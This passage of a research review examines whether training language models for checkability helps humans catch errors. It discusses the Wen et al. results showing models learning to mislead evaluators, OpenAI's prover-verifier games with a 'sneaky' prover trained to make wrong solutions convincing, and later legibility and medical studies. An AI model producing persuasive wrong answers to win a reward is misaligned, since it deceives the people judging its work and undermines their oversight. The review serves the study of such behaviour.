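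The human results are still good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when its reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training does this. The replication doesn't settle that question, because it measured only how often the model was right. Nobody showed its answers to people, so the 28% that were still wrong may or may not have become more convincing.

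The critique is also less damaging to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, although about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness directly, using the known answers and the full set of tests. Outputs were correct more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong ones increased much less than under the other rewards. On the question task, though, the explanations were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure, because the reward did not depend on the argument.

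### A checker that trains on the tricks

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a reward for correct solutions that were also easy to check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), uses a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the checker. Both were versions of GPT-4, and the task was school arithmetic problems with known answers. Each round had two stages:

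1. The researchers trained the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that the checker found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the checker found convincing.

The sneaky solutions were then used to train the next checker, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. Wen's programming reward was also automatic, but it used the same two easy tests throughout, which the model could learn to pass without writing a correct program.

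The prover's reward depended on s, the checker's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- If s was above zero, the reward was s for a solution that fitted the role and −s for one that did not.
- Otherwise, the reward was −1.

A helpful solution could therefore be right and still lose points because the checker rated it less convincing than the others. This pushed the prover to show its working clearly, but correctness was no longer the only goal of the training.

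To test whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. When the researchers trained the model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The checkability game prevented this decline but brought no improvement, since people judged its final solutions about as accurately as those from before the training.

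### What the lost accuracy costs

The checkable model's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other.

A loss of that size can cancel the benefit of easier checking. Suppose people misjudge 30% of the solutions from the model trained only for correctness and 15% of the checkable ones, whether the solutions are right or wrong. These error rates are invented, but one is twice the other, roughly as OpenAI reported. For 1,000 problems, the results would be:

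| | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Right solutions accepted | 560 | 510 |

People catch a larger share of the checkable model's mistakes, but it makes twice as many as the model trained for correctness, so people accept the same number of wrong solutions from each. The actual comparison may favour the checkable model more, because correctness training made solutions hardest to judge on problems that the model often got wrong. If making solutions checkable did not reduce accuracy, the number of wrong solutions accepted would fall to 30.

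Kim and Lee try to achieve this by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small checker can verify it, while keeping the solver's answer. As in OpenAI's game, a sneaky version writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the checker trains on those too.

On 1,024 school arithmetic problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused some of its loss of accuracy. Its score is also far below OpenAI's result. In addition, Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024.

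Kim and Lee used only a model as the checker and ran no test with people. Their evidence that the text became clearer is that the translated solutions generally looked shorter and better organised. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the checker in the second round than in the first. This suggests that the checker had improved, but it does not show that a person would find the text easier to check.

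The translator must argue for the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as GPT-4V had to explain the image classifier's wrong diagnoses in the dermatology study. Kim and Lee's reward subtracts points when a translation makes a wrong answer convincing, but with their settings it subtracts more when the translation is less convincing than average. A translator trained this way could therefore learn to make the solver's mistakes look correct. To find out whether it does, people would have to judge some of those mistakes.

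### Whether people can check what a machine can check

The best evidence that training explanations for a machine checker also makes them easier for people to check is OpenAI's test with 75 people. The test covers one set of school arithmetic problems, which give readers all the facts they need and let them check each step with simple calculations. Even on these problems, the benefit depended on the choice of checker. When the checker had been trained with only a ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover, the training game between them became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A checker as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

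Improving the machine checker also did not always make the text clearer to people. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of the game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the checker, whether or not its solution was right. The checker became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get better at judging the solutions over successive rounds. This result comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have hidden a difference.

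The same pilot suggests that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution calculated 9 × 5 as 36, which is easy to spot. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three but made no arithmetic errors, so a reader has to compare the working with the question to find the mistake.

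Checking only the calculations can miss a large share of such errors. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial school-type problems in which a program can verify every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. For example, if two quantities have the same value, using the wrong one still gives the right number. Such coincidences are more common in these problems than in ordinary arithmetic because all the values ran from 0 to 22. Still, a reward based only on the final answer would give these solutions full credit, and so would the scoring in OpenAI's human test, which counted a solution as right if its final answer was right.

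In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 newer open models. They gave small models progressively longer portions of each piece to see how soon they could reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models.

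Roytburg and colleagues' table is more mixed than their conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest for helping small models. In this sample, greater accuracy neither guaranteed more useful reasoning nor ruled it out. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helping small models. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but the rank correlation across the 12 models is only about −0.17.

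The measure also uses only problems that all the large models solved. It therefore tests whether reasoning helps a small model finish a correct solution, but not whether it exposes a wrong one, which matters most for over-reliance. In a separate test, the measure gave some indication of how well small models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but less for reasoning that depended on facts. No people took part, so the study cannot replace repeating OpenAI's human test with current models.

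### What is missing for medicine

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), a study of medical exam questions, fifteen people compared a small model's answers before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers more than five times as often as the original's. But the researchers asked them which answer followed the required format and was more clearly reasoned, and did not test whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. That matters because in Wen's experiments, approval rose while evaluators' judgement got worse.

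In some medical training, a developer could reward correct diagnoses because the answers are known, as when a biopsy has confirmed whether a mole was a melanoma. It is harder to deal with explanations that cite a real feature but support a wrong diagnosis, as with the asymmetrical but benign mole in the dermatology study. In arithmetic, a wrong answer means the working contains an error, so a checker trained on wrong answers can learn to look for it. With the mole, a checker might learn to reject the explanation only because it recognises benign moles better than the reader does, and its approval would then be a second opinion that the reader cannot check.

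Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only fields where people can justify a conclusion in words, unlike recognising a face. Parts of reading a scan or a skin image may also be hard to put into words. To find out whether checkability training helps in medicine, researchers would have to give doctors right and wrong diagnoses, each explained once by a model with the training and once by a model without it. If the training works, doctors should reject more of the wrong diagnoses when the trained model explains them, without rejecting more of the right ones.
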